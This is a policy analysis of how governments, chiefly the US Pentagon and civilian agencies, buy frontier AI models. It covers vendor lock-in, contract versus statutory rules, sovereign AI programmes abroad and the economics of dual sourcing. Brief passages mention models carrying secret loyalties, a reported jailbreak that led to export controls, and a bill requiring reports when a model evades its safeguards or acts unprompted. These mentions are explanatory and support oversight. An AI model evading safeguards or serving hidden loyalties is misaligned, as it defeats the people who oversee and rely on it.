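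Early access to new models raises a similar problem. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a later article on the same risks, notes that a recent executive order will give parts of the US government privileged access to frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. This head start may matter little at an ordinary pace of progress, but it could matter a lot if AI research had sped up as Davidson and colleagues describe. Having more labs take part would widen the government's lead.

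Dividing a system among several organisations also doesn't make it safer by itself. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares six AI systems used under different political regimes, from the United States to China, and finds that both centralised and fragmented systems can support authoritarian rule. Security agencies often run centralised systems without formal oversight, while responsibility in fragmented systems is so spread out that it is hard to hold anyone to account. Six cases are too few to show how common either problem is, but they are a reason not to treat having several vendors as a safeguard.

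The objection that companies should not be checking the government at all is only partly convincing. Michael calls Anthropic's limits undemocratic. Forethought, which worries far more about abuse by governments than Michael does, also thinks companies are badly placed to police them, partly because contracts often forbid labs from keeping any data on what officials do with their models. But a lab can train a model to refuse certain orders, and this works even if the lab never sees the orders.

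Davidson and colleagues don't rely on the number of suppliers alone. They also want rules that government AI must not serve partisan interests and that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Forethought's later article suggests further measures:

- training government AI to follow the law, even when an official instructs it otherwise
- requiring several people to authorise the use of autonomous force
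- logging how agencies use AI, and automatically reporting suspicious behaviour to courts or congressional committees
- letting whistleblowers in national security agencies speak to Congress
- giving Congress's auditors more capacity to examine military and intelligence AI.

This is the best available answer to the objection, though most of it is still only proposed. Trump's memorandum requires AI use to respect the Constitution and civil liberties, but it makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance, and they belong to the same executive branch that buys and uses the models. The proposed rules would also have to bind every vendor. Otherwise officials could satisfy the multi-vendor policy and still send their most questionable requests to whichever lab's model refuses least.

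Buying from several labs could help keep the government itself in check if different parts of it used different labs. Forethought wants Congress and the courts to adopt AI too, and suggests that AI systems could examine other AI systems' records. If Congress's auditors used a model from a lab that did not supply the Pentagon, a secret loyalty in the Pentagon's model would be less likely to affect the audit. The auditors would still need a legal right to see the Pentagon's logs.

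## The case that exit rights, law and in-house capacity matter more than the number of vendors

An agency can hold contracts with four labs and still depend on one of them. Suppose it keeps its documents in that lab's cloud, in a format other companies' software can't read. Its staff have spent a year learning to instruct that lab's model, and none of them can judge whether another model would do the work as well. The other three contracts let the agency buy elsewhere, but moving could cost more than accepting a price rise.

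People who hold the third position therefore judge a purchase by how hard it would be for the government to leave the vendor. Many also argue that legislation should set the rules for military and police AI, because an agreement between officials and vendors is not a public decision about how the state may use force or watch its citizens, however many vendors are involved.

### Four decades of outsourcing

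Toh and Mullins trace the Pentagon's dependence to choices officials made long before language models existed. During the Second World War, government planners allocated scarce materials and set prices and wages. From the late 1970s, and faster in the 1980s and 1990s, the government handed technology development to companies and gave up much of its own ability to build weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. Officials expected commercial competition to bring faster and cheaper innovation. But defence budgets fell after the Cold War, the industry merged into a handful of firms, and costs did not come down.

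The main AI example is Maven. Google was the Pentagon's primary partner on the project until 2018, when thousands of employees protested and the company withdrew. Palantir took over the contract. Taxpayers paid to develop the Maven Smart System, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the American military and its allies. The platform holds the Pentagon's sensor data and targeting tools, whichever lab's model runs inside it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, names Palantir and the drone maker Anduril as the two companies leading the growth in Pentagon AI contracts. Adding another lab does not reduce the Pentagon's dependence on either company.

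Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own capacity, starting with the data systems that models learn from and turn into intelligence. They would still buy commercial technology, and they accept that building expertise will be inefficient and expensive at first.

This history also gives some support to a multi-vendor strategy. Costs stayed high after the number of defence firms shrank, so it is hard to say how much of the harm came from outsourcing and how much from mergers. The Pentagon has never been able to build frontier models, and few governments could afford to at the costs Belfield projects. The Pentagon could more realistically take back control over its data and over how it tests what it buys.

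The administration's break with Anthropic is better evidence for their view. In October 2026, eight months after the administration barred the company from federal contracts, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement for Claude. Officials had other labs under contract but were struggling to remove Claude from the systems that used it.

### Rules by contract and rules by law

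Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, calls the American approach to military AI "regulation by contract". *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that the rules increasingly come from agreements between the government and individual vendors. These agreements bind only the parties that sign them and can change without any public process. OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated their February 2026 deal in a few days, then amended its surveillance terms after a public backlash. OpenAI's chief executive announced the new wording on social media.

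Tillipman also doubts that a lab could enforce such terms. When a contract allows any lawful use, the government decides at the time of use what is lawful. Under an ordinary federal contract, a lab that disagrees typically has to keep working and seek money later. Prototype agreements like those of July 2025 fall outside the law that created this disputes process, so a lab has only the remedies it negotiated. If its model runs inside an integrator's software, the relevant terms may be in a separate agreement between the two companies.

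A lab could end the contract, but by then the use it objects to has already happened, and the government may not let it leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used government powers to keep the model until it had a replacement. A state that can't do without a vendor has a strong reason to stop that vendor from leaving.

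She thinks technical controls run by the lab could do more than contract wording, because they can block a use before it happens. But in his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth told the department to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. She concludes that Congress and the courts should settle questions of surveillance, targeting and intelligence oversight. ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute* (2026) summarises a similar argument by Daniel Castro, who objects to settling such questions through executive pressure or private contract terms.

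The argument doesn't depend on siding with Anthropic. An article in Lawfare asks whether a future president should be able to drop xAI if it refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Anyone who answers yes has a reason to protect the state's ability to drop vendors, whichever party is in power.

The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that states should deliberately use procurement to govern military AI. International law already calls for legal reviews of new weapons, but these reviews assess whether a state may lawfully use a weapon, while purchasing requirements can shape its design. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) points out that the Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, so its conditions can become rules in practice well beyond the military.

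These views are compatible if a legislature decides what the state may do and officials then write its decisions into contracts, but they conflict when the legislature hasn't decided. Contract terms may then be the only specific rules, and a country that waits for legislation could wait for years.

### What Congress was considering in 2026

The American attempt to put such rules into law that has progressed furthest is in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), Congress's annual defence policy bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. That version would require military AI systems to let human operators supervise them and intervene, and to record how they selected targets. It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. According to Bloomberg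 Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the bill would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States.

These rules would apply whichever lab supplied the model, even one whose model never refused a request. But the House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while only the committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

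A separate bipartisan bill concerns what the Pentagon knows about its suppliers. Jim Banks, a Republican senator, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act in October 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to tell the department:

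- how they secure their models, and who has access to the weights
- about any theft of weights or similar national security incident, within 72 hours of discovering it
- about serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour, within seven days of finding that the problem is material
- at least every 90 days, that the information they have given is still accurate and complete.

Officials would have a better basis for deciding whether to stop using a model if they learned within a week of worrying behaviour, such as the model evading its safeguards or acting without a prompt. All four awards of July 2025 would count if the Pentagon measured the $100 million by their ceilings, but none would if it used the money committed at signing.

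The bill imposes duties mainly on the companies. Senator Gillibrand's earlier bill, from June, went further in regulating the state. *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act Section by Section* (2026), from her office, describes similar reporting deadlines and a requirement that an identified person or chain of people answer for every high-consequence use of AI, including in detention and domestic surveillance.

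### Contract terms for leaving

Outside national security, the American government already has rules meant to make AI vendors easier to leave. The White House budget office, OMB, set them out in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, which warns agencies against "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". The Biden administration's version, OMB's *M-24-18* (2024), also required steps against lock-in, so the policy has survived a change of party.

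M-25-22 directs agencies to deal with vendor lock-in when they invite bids, sign a contract and end it. Its main protections are data and model portability, knowledge transfer and pricing transparency.

Data portability means an agency can take its data in a form that another vendor can use without expensive conversion. For a system that answers questions about benefits, the data might include source documents, records of past answers and staff corrections. Once an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should agree with the vendor on the data's format, any end date for access, and a transfer plan.

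Knowledge transfer means the vendor passes on what its people know about the system, such as why they set it up as they did and how it tends to fail. Without it, the agency may own all its data and still need the old vendor's engineers to make sense of it.

When prices are transparent, an agency can compare the cost of staying with a vendor to the cost of switching. The memorandum suggests favouring bidders who publish uniform prices and who don't require a minimum spend or offer exclusive discounts that push agencies to give all their business to one company.

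The rules apply to bids invited on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts that agencies extend after that date. But they have large gaps. They don't apply to intelligence agencies or to AI that is part of a national security system, which probably excludes much of the Pentagon's spending. They also exempt common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. Contracts the rules do cover must include terms on lock-in where applicable, but agencies can largely choose which protections to ask for.

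Model portability is the hardest protection to get from a frontier lab. The memorandum suggests that agencies obtain rights to models produced under a contract. But a version of Claude or GPT tuned for an agency is little use without the underlying weights, which the lab keeps. The agency would do better to secure the examples used for tuning, because it could tune a different model with them.

### A shared access layer

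If an agency builds its software directly on one lab's service, it has to rewrite part of that software to change labs. It can instead connect the software once to an access layer, which passes requests to whichever model the agency selects.

GSA runs such a layer, called USAi, for civilian agencies. When GSA launched it in 2025, it presented USAi as a place to explore models before buying them. Staff can use a chatbot, and an agency's own programs can call models through a programming interface, for instance to draft purchasing documents. More than 25 agencies were using USAi in June 2026, and GSA planned to add 60 by the end of the year, according to MeriTalk (2026). GenAI.mil gives Pentagon staff a similar choice of models.

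USAi was free at first, but Nextgov's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026) reported in April that this would end. GSA's price list, *Buy SI*, now gives the cost as a platform fee plus usage. When the change appeared, FedScoop could not get details of the fee from GSA (*USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). *Buy SI* also lists Google's Gemini at 47 cents per agency until February 2027, so an agency that looks only at this year's budget may see little reason to pay for a neutral layer such as USAi.

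An agency that changes models through a layer still has much of the work to do. Staff write prompts to suit one model, and instructions that produce a clean table from that model may produce a table with three paragraphs of commentary from another. Tuned models stay with the lab that hosts them. People who have learned when to distrust one model have to learn this again for its replacement. The more steps an AI system carries out by itself, the more an agency has to retest after a change.

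In *GSA Weighs Cost Model for USAi Platform in 2027* (2026), GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told MeriTalk that USAi gives agencies a baseline level of access and is not an "end-all, be-all". The platform also makes agencies dependent on GSA, because if GSA removes a model, every agency that uses it through USAi loses it at once. When President Trump ordered all agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, each had to find and remove its own uses. A shared platform would make such an order easier to carry out, whether or not it was justified.

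### Open-weight models on government machines

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run them. If a government runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer can't suddenly withdraw it, raise its price or change it, and the government's data can stay on those machines. M-25-22 also lists open-source licences among the things agencies can favour when they compare bids.

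The best open-weight models trail the frontier by some months. This lag matters a lot in cyber defence, where an attacker may have the newer model, but much less in summarising letters from the public. An agency that takes six months to approve a new model is already using one that is half a year old.

American agencies also have fewer open-weight models to choose from than the public, since many of the strongest are Chinese. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 bans certain foreign AI products, including those of the Chinese lab DeepSeek. A ban is understandable given the risk of secret loyalties, but it leaves the government with fallback models that may be further behind the frontier.

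The state must also pay for the chips and for engineers to keep the model running. If the model sits unused until an emergency, nobody will have tested the prompts or learned its weaknesses. Giving it some routine work all year would keep it ready, though the results on that work would be somewhat worse.

A state that runs its own model is also free of a lab's limits on use. Government engineers who hold the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests without any outside company knowing. The more independent a state becomes of its vendors, the more it needs the kind of law that Tillipman and Castro want.

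### Staff who can test a model

An agency that can't tell whether a rival's model is better has to rely on salespeople or keep its current vendor. M-25-22 directs agencies to test systems before buying and to secure the right to keep testing them, for example every quarter. For independent evaluations, agencies must use their own data, as close as possible to the data in real use, and should keep it from the vendor so that the vendor can't tune a model to the test. An agency with a few hundred test cases drawn from this data could run them on a competitor's model within days and see how switching would affect its error rate.

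The 2026 defence act requires a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, and to finish assessing the department's major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues observe that labs release new frontier models many times a year, so the Pentagon may replace some models before the team has assessed them. The requirement covers systems with at least 500 users a year, which could leave out a powerful model that few people use.

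Good evaluators are expensive, partly because the labs want to hire them too. Suppose a team of 50 costs $300,000 per person, or $15 million a year. That is about 0.2 per cent of the $7.2 billion in federal AI obligations that Brookings counted, though those contracts run over several years. The United States could easily afford such a team, but a small country's health ministry could not and might need to share one with other ministries or with allies.

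But American policy has been moving the other way. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on Hegseth's AI strategy, warns that retirements, buyouts and job cuts are depleting the workforce that handles purchasing. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds, although the Senate committee wants that office to check whether military AI works in realistic conditions. Gledhill, in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, warns that the defence bill would roll back testing requirements and the disclosures that help officials work out what a product really costs.

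## Does favouring a home company produce a capable supplier?

France, Canada, Germany and South Korea have given home companies public contracts, money or computing power in pursuit of what their governments call "sovereign AI". Fortune (2026) describes these as attempts to offer alternatives to American and Chinese technology, with local companies building powerful models on local infrastructure. By late 2026 none of the four countries had a model that matched the best American ones, and Germany's company had given up building large models.

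Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one index. In the version it released in October, 60 per cent of the weight goes to tests whose questions or answers are kept private so that labs can't train on them. The table below adds scores for two Chinese models from Yang (2026) in the Chinese outlet DoNews, and Mistral's score from the researcher Sebastian Raschka's gallery of models.

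| Model | Country | Index score, October to early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | United States | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | United States | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | United States | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | China | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 | China | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 26 |

Raschka points out that the tests are mostly in English, so the index may undersell a model built for French or Korean users.

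### France and Mistral

France has supported Mistral mainly as a customer. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets the services and public bodies linked to the ministry use Mistral's models and software on French-controlled infrastructure. The ministry did not publish a price. The state investment bank, Bpifrance, has also joined some of Mistral's funding rounds, but most of the company's money has come from private investors.

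In return, France has a supplier that trains its own models on its own machines. Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch in about two months, using 4,000 Nvidia chips in its European data centres (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). It planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security specialists and government authorities before publishing the weights. More training in those weeks raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

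Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. It reports that Large 4 scored 19.7 per cent on FrontierCode, which tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes, and that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 19.3 per cent. But Yang reports 28 per cent for a version of the same DeepSeek model on the same test, so Mistral's claim seems to depend on which version or setting it compared against.

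The overall gap with the frontier doesn't depend on that dispute. Large 4's coding score in Raschka's gallery is lower than Mistral's own results imply, perhaps because the score comes from the earlier preview. Using Mistral's results instead would raise the model's total only from 26 to about 28. Mistral also published blind comparisons in which graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5's code to Large 4's 78 per cent of the time.

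Large 4 is much cheaper, though. Mistral charges $0.70 per million tokens (word fragments) that a user sends and $2.10 per million that the model writes. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* lists $4 and $20 for Anthropic's model. A ministry might reasonably choose Large 4 to summarise routine correspondence even if it had no concern about foreign suppliers.

It is hard to say how much the French government contributed to this. The ministry's agreement was less than a year old when Large 4 came out, and Mistral would probably have built the model without it. The French case is therefore better evidence that a state can use a capable home company than that it can create one.

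### Canada, Germany and a shared champion

Canada's support for Cohere, a Toronto lab, began in December 2024, when the federal government committed up to C$240 million towards the company's use of a new Canadian data centre. In August 2025 the government signed a memorandum with Cohere about using Cohere's tools in the public service. By October 2026 the government was a shareholder or about to become one. The investment research site Sacra lists the government among the new investors in a funding round that aims to raise up to C$7 billion, though Cohere has not disclosed how much it has received so far.

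Canada now has a growing company, Cohere, that specialises in models businesses and ministries can run under their own control. The Logic reports that Cohere's annualised revenue reached about US$240 million in 2025. But its models are not at the frontier. Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top five places in Artificial Analysis's October ranking, and Google is sixth with a score of 50, so any Cohere model in the ranking scored 50 or lower.

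Germany's candidate was Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019. It had strong political support and some public customers, including the state of Baden-Württemberg, which worked with it on F13, a writing and summarising assistant for civil servants. Aleph Alpha raised about US$520 million in all, according to The Logic, much of it from German companies, but announced no new outside financing after November 2023.

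The company then stopped competing to build large language models and parted with its founder, Jonas Andrulis, as The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* reports. On 24 April 2026 Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced that they would combine. Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), the official release, describes the deal as an alliance that will create a "globally competitive AI champion". The reported split of shares, 90 per cent for Cohere's shareholders and 10 per cent for Aleph Alpha's, looks more like a takeover.

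German public bodies still benefit from the deal. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, committed €500 million in financing, and the combined company will run some of its technology on Schwarz's German cloud. A ministry in Berlin could therefore keep its data in Germany while buying models from a company run mainly from Toronto. That may be a good arrangement, and sharing costs between two allied countries is more realistic than each paying for its own lab. But the combined company isn't the German model-maker that Aleph Alpha's supporters wanted. A government that favours a home company can't count on it staying in the country or continuing to train models.

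### South Korea's elimination rounds

South Korea tried to avoid picking the wrong company by making several compete. The science ministry launched its national foundation model project in June 2025, aiming for at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. In August it chose five teams. Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* lists them as Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. The state would supply chips, data and support for hiring, and drop one team every six months.

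In the first round, in January 2026, the ministry dropped two teams, Naver Cloud and NC AI (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, 2026). Naver, one of the country's largest internet companies, failed the originality requirement because its model reused a component from the Chinese company Alibaba. Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* describes a dispute over whether the evaluators had taken Naver's explanation into account. According to Digital Today, the ministry then held an extra selection round to fill the vacant place. Motif Technologies, a smaller company that had missed out in 2025, won the place.

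In August 2026 the ministry dropped Motif again and kept Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) sets out the marking scheme:

- 40 points for benchmark tests
- 35 points for experts' assessments
- 25 points for users' assessments, from 49 people who work with AI and a panel of nearly 200 members of the public.

Motif had the highest score of the four on Artificial Analysis's index, and Han and Kim (2026) report that it was competitive in both the benchmark and expert categories. It lost on the users' scores, where five points separated first place from last. So the ministry stopped funding the team whose model did best on the international index and kept funding the other three.

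The ministry can defend this because officials have to use whatever the programme produces, and a company whose model scores well but frustrates its users is a poor supplier. The surviving teams had also shown practical results, with SK Telecom supplying its model for defence applications and Upstage running its own on chips from the Korean company FuriosaAI. But the programme eliminated one team for lack of originality and another for lack of usability, so it was no longer selecting simply for the most capable model.

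None of the teams came near the 95 per cent target. Motif scored 47 on the version of the index then in use, about 75 per cent of the best Claude model's 63. Money Today put the score needed to meet the target at more than 57. (Artificial Analysis has since made the index harder, so these scores can't be compared with those in the table.) The research firm SemiAnalysis nevertheless calls South Korea the clear leader in sovereign AI.

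By autumn the government was questioning the project's design. Herald Economy (2026) put spending on the project at 200 billion won, roughly $150 million. The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, told iNews24 that companies and experts agreed the country had to concentrate its resources instead of spreading them over several teams (Ahn, 2026). The ministry now plans a separate frontier programme worth 4.7 trillion won, or $3.5 billion. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion of this is for 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips and 800 billion is for training data, and that companies must match the state's investment with private money.

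Ryu said it was unrealistic, even with that budget, to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies. The aim is to come close to the best Chinese open models, which would mean a score in the mid-40s on the October index. Both Chinese and American labs will have improved their models by the time the programme delivers anything.

The government has not settled who will get the money. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, told parliament that the ministry first meant to give the frontier work to the two winners of the existing competition, according to Seo (2026) in iNews24. But the new project would supply at least ten times the roughly 1,000 chips each team received in the old one, and officials feared being accused of favouring particular companies. They switched to an open call and decided to buy shares instead of giving grants. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition member, objected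 that a company holding about 16 trillion won of public and private capital could still give a few a monopoly privilege.

The old competition continues alongside the new programme, and the ministry expects to name its two finalists in February 2027. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes the management professor Lee Seong-yeob, who expects companies and public bodies to prefer a successful frontier model to the national one, and doubts that the country needs both. In *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026), an industry official says that elimination could make a team look technically weak, which would hurt a company that also has to win private customers.

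The competition was still a fairly cheap way to learn. The government spent about four per cent of the new programme's budget, saw six teams build models to a deadline, and found out that 1,000 chips each would not be enough. If it had given the full $3.5 billion to a favourite in 2025, it might well have chosen Naver. It will lose much of the benefit, though, if it ignores what the earlier rounds revealed about the teams when it runs the open call.

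### Britain's memoranda with foreign labs

The United Kingdom has taken a different course, signing memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. Google DeepMind, the country's best-known lab, is based in London but belongs to an American company. The memoranda set out shared aims, such as using AI in public services and investing in British infrastructure, but they aren't legally binding and don't commit the government to buy anything.

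So Britain gave the labs very little beyond ministers' attention and a good chance of later work. Some of that work followed in January 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with support for jobseekers. British officials can use models that score 57 or 58 on the October index without paying to develop one. The government has put its own effort into the AI Security Institute, which tests labs' models and helps the state judge what it is buying.

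But a memorandum doesn't oblige a lab to keep supplying a foreign government, and it couldn't override an order from Washington if it did.

### The export controls of June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its newest and most capable models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. It covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign staff.

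The order did not require a general shutdown (CADE, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*). But Anthropic turned both models off for all its customers that night, including Americans, to be sure of complying (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). It probably had no quick way to sort users by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need controls for this in its guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic's other models kept working, according to a company statement that the blog Awesome Capital (2026) reproduced.

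The official reason was national security. According to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, Amazon had reportedly shown the Trump administration a report on a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that gave access to Mythos 5 and threatened American security. The firm says the White House then became worried that China could use the model.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice that Willison (2026) quotes, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Most customers had gone without the two models for about 19 days. Edwards (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic had added new filters to block the harmful requests, and that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described two weeks of work with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. A few days before the general return,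 the government had reopened Mythos 5 to a limited group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.

The order in which access was restored is the best evidence for the sovereignty argument. When the United States considered a model too dangerous to share, it cut off allies as well as adversaries, and when it began restoring access, American organisations came first. A hospital network in Lyon or Seoul was not in line to regain access, whatever its contract with Anthropic promised.

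The episode was also milder than it could have been. The models were new, so few customers can have depended on them heavily. A foreign ministry could have gone back to an older Claude model or turned to OpenAI or Google, and either choice would probably have been better than a home model. Contracts with several American labs were enough protection in June because the order applied to only one of them. They would not protect against an order covering every American lab, and the Commerce Department has authority over them all. In that case, only a supplier outside American jurisdiction or a model already on the state's own machines would help.

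### Whether a weaker home supplier is worth its cost as insurance

Suppose frontier AI saves a government $2 billion a year, and a home model could save half as much. Losing access to frontier AI for 19 days would cost about $104 million without a home model and $52 million with one. A $3.5 billion programme like South Korea's would need about 67 such interruptions to pay for itself. If the United States cut the country off for a year, the home model would save $1 billion, so the programme would pay for itself after three and a half years without access.

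These figures are invented, and they leave out the companies and hospitals that would also lose access, as well as whatever the home lab earns for the state in normal times. South Korea, which is buying shares, could recover some of its money, as could Canada. Still, short interruptions alone can't justify spending on this scale. The case for it has to rest on long interruptions, or on work such as cyber defence where even a few weeks without a good model could do lasting damage.

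The calculation is also a reason not to make the home company the main supplier. If officials had to use its model for everything, the government in this example would lose $1 billion every year, as much as it would lose in a year when the United States cut it off. It would do better to use frontier models for most work and keep the home lab as a second source, a vendor that stays able to supply the same thing. The home lab would need enough real work to keep its staff and approvals current.

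Keeping an open-weight model ready on government machines is cheaper than funding a lab. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 both scored higher than Large 4 in October, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in early November, scored much higher still. A state that distrusts Chinese models can download Mistral's instead, if the licence allows it. Belgium or Denmark can therefore get much of the protection that France's support for Mistral provides without paying for any of that support.

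A home lab, unlike a downloaded model, has engineers who can explain how they trained the model, repair it and produce the next version. If Mistral or Moonshot stopped publishing weights, every country relying on them would have a model that fell further behind each month. A government with a home lab could also negotiate more firmly with American labs, though it would have little leverage if the home model scored 26 and the American one scored 58.

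A country with a home lab still depends on the United States for chips. Mistral trained Large 4 on Nvidia's chips, and South Korea plans to spend more than four-fifths of its frontier budget on them. The US government could restrict their export, as it restricted access to Fable 5. The effect would be slower, because chips already in a French data centre would keep running. The state would have months or years to respond instead of one evening. Upstage's use of Korean chips from FuriosaAI is a small step towards ending this dependence, but those chips run finished models, and the ministry still wants Nvidia's for training.

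Whether the insurance is worth buying therefore depends on who pays for most of it. Private investors paid for most of France's usable second source, so continuing to give Mistral regular work for the armed forces looks sensible even if its models stay well behind. South Korea would be paying billions for a model that its own vice minister doesn't expect to match the American frontier. It may have good industrial reasons to do so, but it would protect public services better by spending the money on chips, engineers and a tested copy of someone else's model.

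## Does a second supplier lower what the state pays?

Keeping a second supplier costs money, whether it is a home lab or another American one. Supporters of buying from several labs hope that lower prices will recover some of that money. Since the 1960s, economists have studied whether second suppliers lower prices in American weapons buying. According to Burnett and Kovacic's *Reform of United States Weapons Acquisition Policy*, dual sourcing, in which two companies make the same weapon or close substitutes, became the Pentagon's preferred way to buy in the 1980s. Since then, second suppliers have often lowered prices, but splitting the work has sometimes raised them, and the result depends heavily on how the buyer divides the orders.

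### What splitting the work costs

Manufacturers' costs usually fall with practice. On an experience curve, the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. Suppose a missile's average cost falls 20 per cent with each doubling, and one company would build 1,000 at an average of $100,000. If two companies build 500 each, both stop one doubling short, so the average cost rises to $100,000 divided by 0.8, or $125,000. Splitting the order among four companies raises it to about $156,000.

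The state then saves money only if competition cuts the profit on each missile by more than $25,000. If the single company would have charged $140,000, the two rivals must accept less than $15,000 profit per missile. If it would have charged only $120,000, the state pays more under the split even if both rivals sell at cost.

The penalty can be nearly as large in real programmes. In *Defense Acquisitions*, Sullivan (2007) testified for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditors, on buying engines for the F-35 fighter from two makers instead of one. Splitting the work equally would have added $3.0 billion, or about 17 per cent, to a production bill of $17.6 billion, mainly because each maker would have had less practice. A 70/30 split would have added $2.1 billion.

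These calculations assume that companies learn equally fast with or without a rival. In *Impact of Continuous Competition on Operations and Support Costs* (2011), Gansler, Lucyshyn and Vorhis, who favour dual sourcing, call this a misunderstanding. They argue that a company's costs often stop falling when it has no rival, while competition pushes both companies down the learning curve faster. If they are right, a rival can lower costs as well as profits.

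Practice also gives the first supplier knowledge of its costs that it can hide from the government. *Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve* (Anton and Yao, 1987) models a government that first buys a weapon from the company that developed it, then has a second source bid against that company for the rest of the order. Only the developer knows its true costs, and it is tempted to overstate them so that the government will pay more. Under the contract that costs the government least, a developer that reports high costs can lose the business, because the government switches from the new weapon to an alternative that costs even more.

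That makes it risky for a low-cost developer to exaggerate its costs, though it looks wasteful. For an agency buying AI, the costlier alternative might be to have staff do the work by hand. The threat to use that alternative works only if the lab believes the agency would carry it out.

### Why bidders who expect a share may keep prices high

Splitting an order can also weaken the competition the buyer wanted. *Split Awards, Procurement, and Innovation* (Anton and Yao, 1989) models an auction in which the buyer may give one supplier the whole order or divide it, and the suppliers know each other's costs.

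Suppose two labs bid to run an assistant for a ministry. Serving the whole ministry would cost either lab $100 million. Serving half would cost $45 million, which is less than half as much because serving everyone would stretch the lab's staff. Each lab names a price for the whole and a price for half, and the ministry accepts either one bid for the whole or both bids for half, whichever costs less.

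If the ministry had to choose a single winner, the labs would undercut each other until the price reached about $100 million. If it can split the work, both labs can ask $110 million for the whole and $55 million for half. The ministry splits the work and pays $110 million in total, and each lab makes $10 million because its half costs it $45 million. A lab that tried to win everything would have to charge less than $110 million for work that costs it $100 million, so it would make less than $10 million. Neither lab has a reason to cut its price, even if the two never communicate.

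The split is efficient because it cuts the cost of the work from $100 million to $90 million. But the labs keep all of that saving, and the ministry pays $10 million extra. Anton and Yao's model generally produces this combination of efficient production and collusive prices.

They also find that a buyer may still prefer to allow splits, because the prospect of a profitable share gives suppliers a reason to invest in getting better before the contest starts. Suppliers have little reason to do so if they expect an all-or-nothing contest to wipe out their profits.

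The suppliers don't need to know each other's costs for this to happen. Anton and Yao (1992), in *Coordination in Split Award Auctions*, point out that the price of a split is the sum of two offers, so either supplier can veto it by asking too much for its part. Both must therefore cooperate to get a split, which they do by asking a price that doesn't vary with their own costs.

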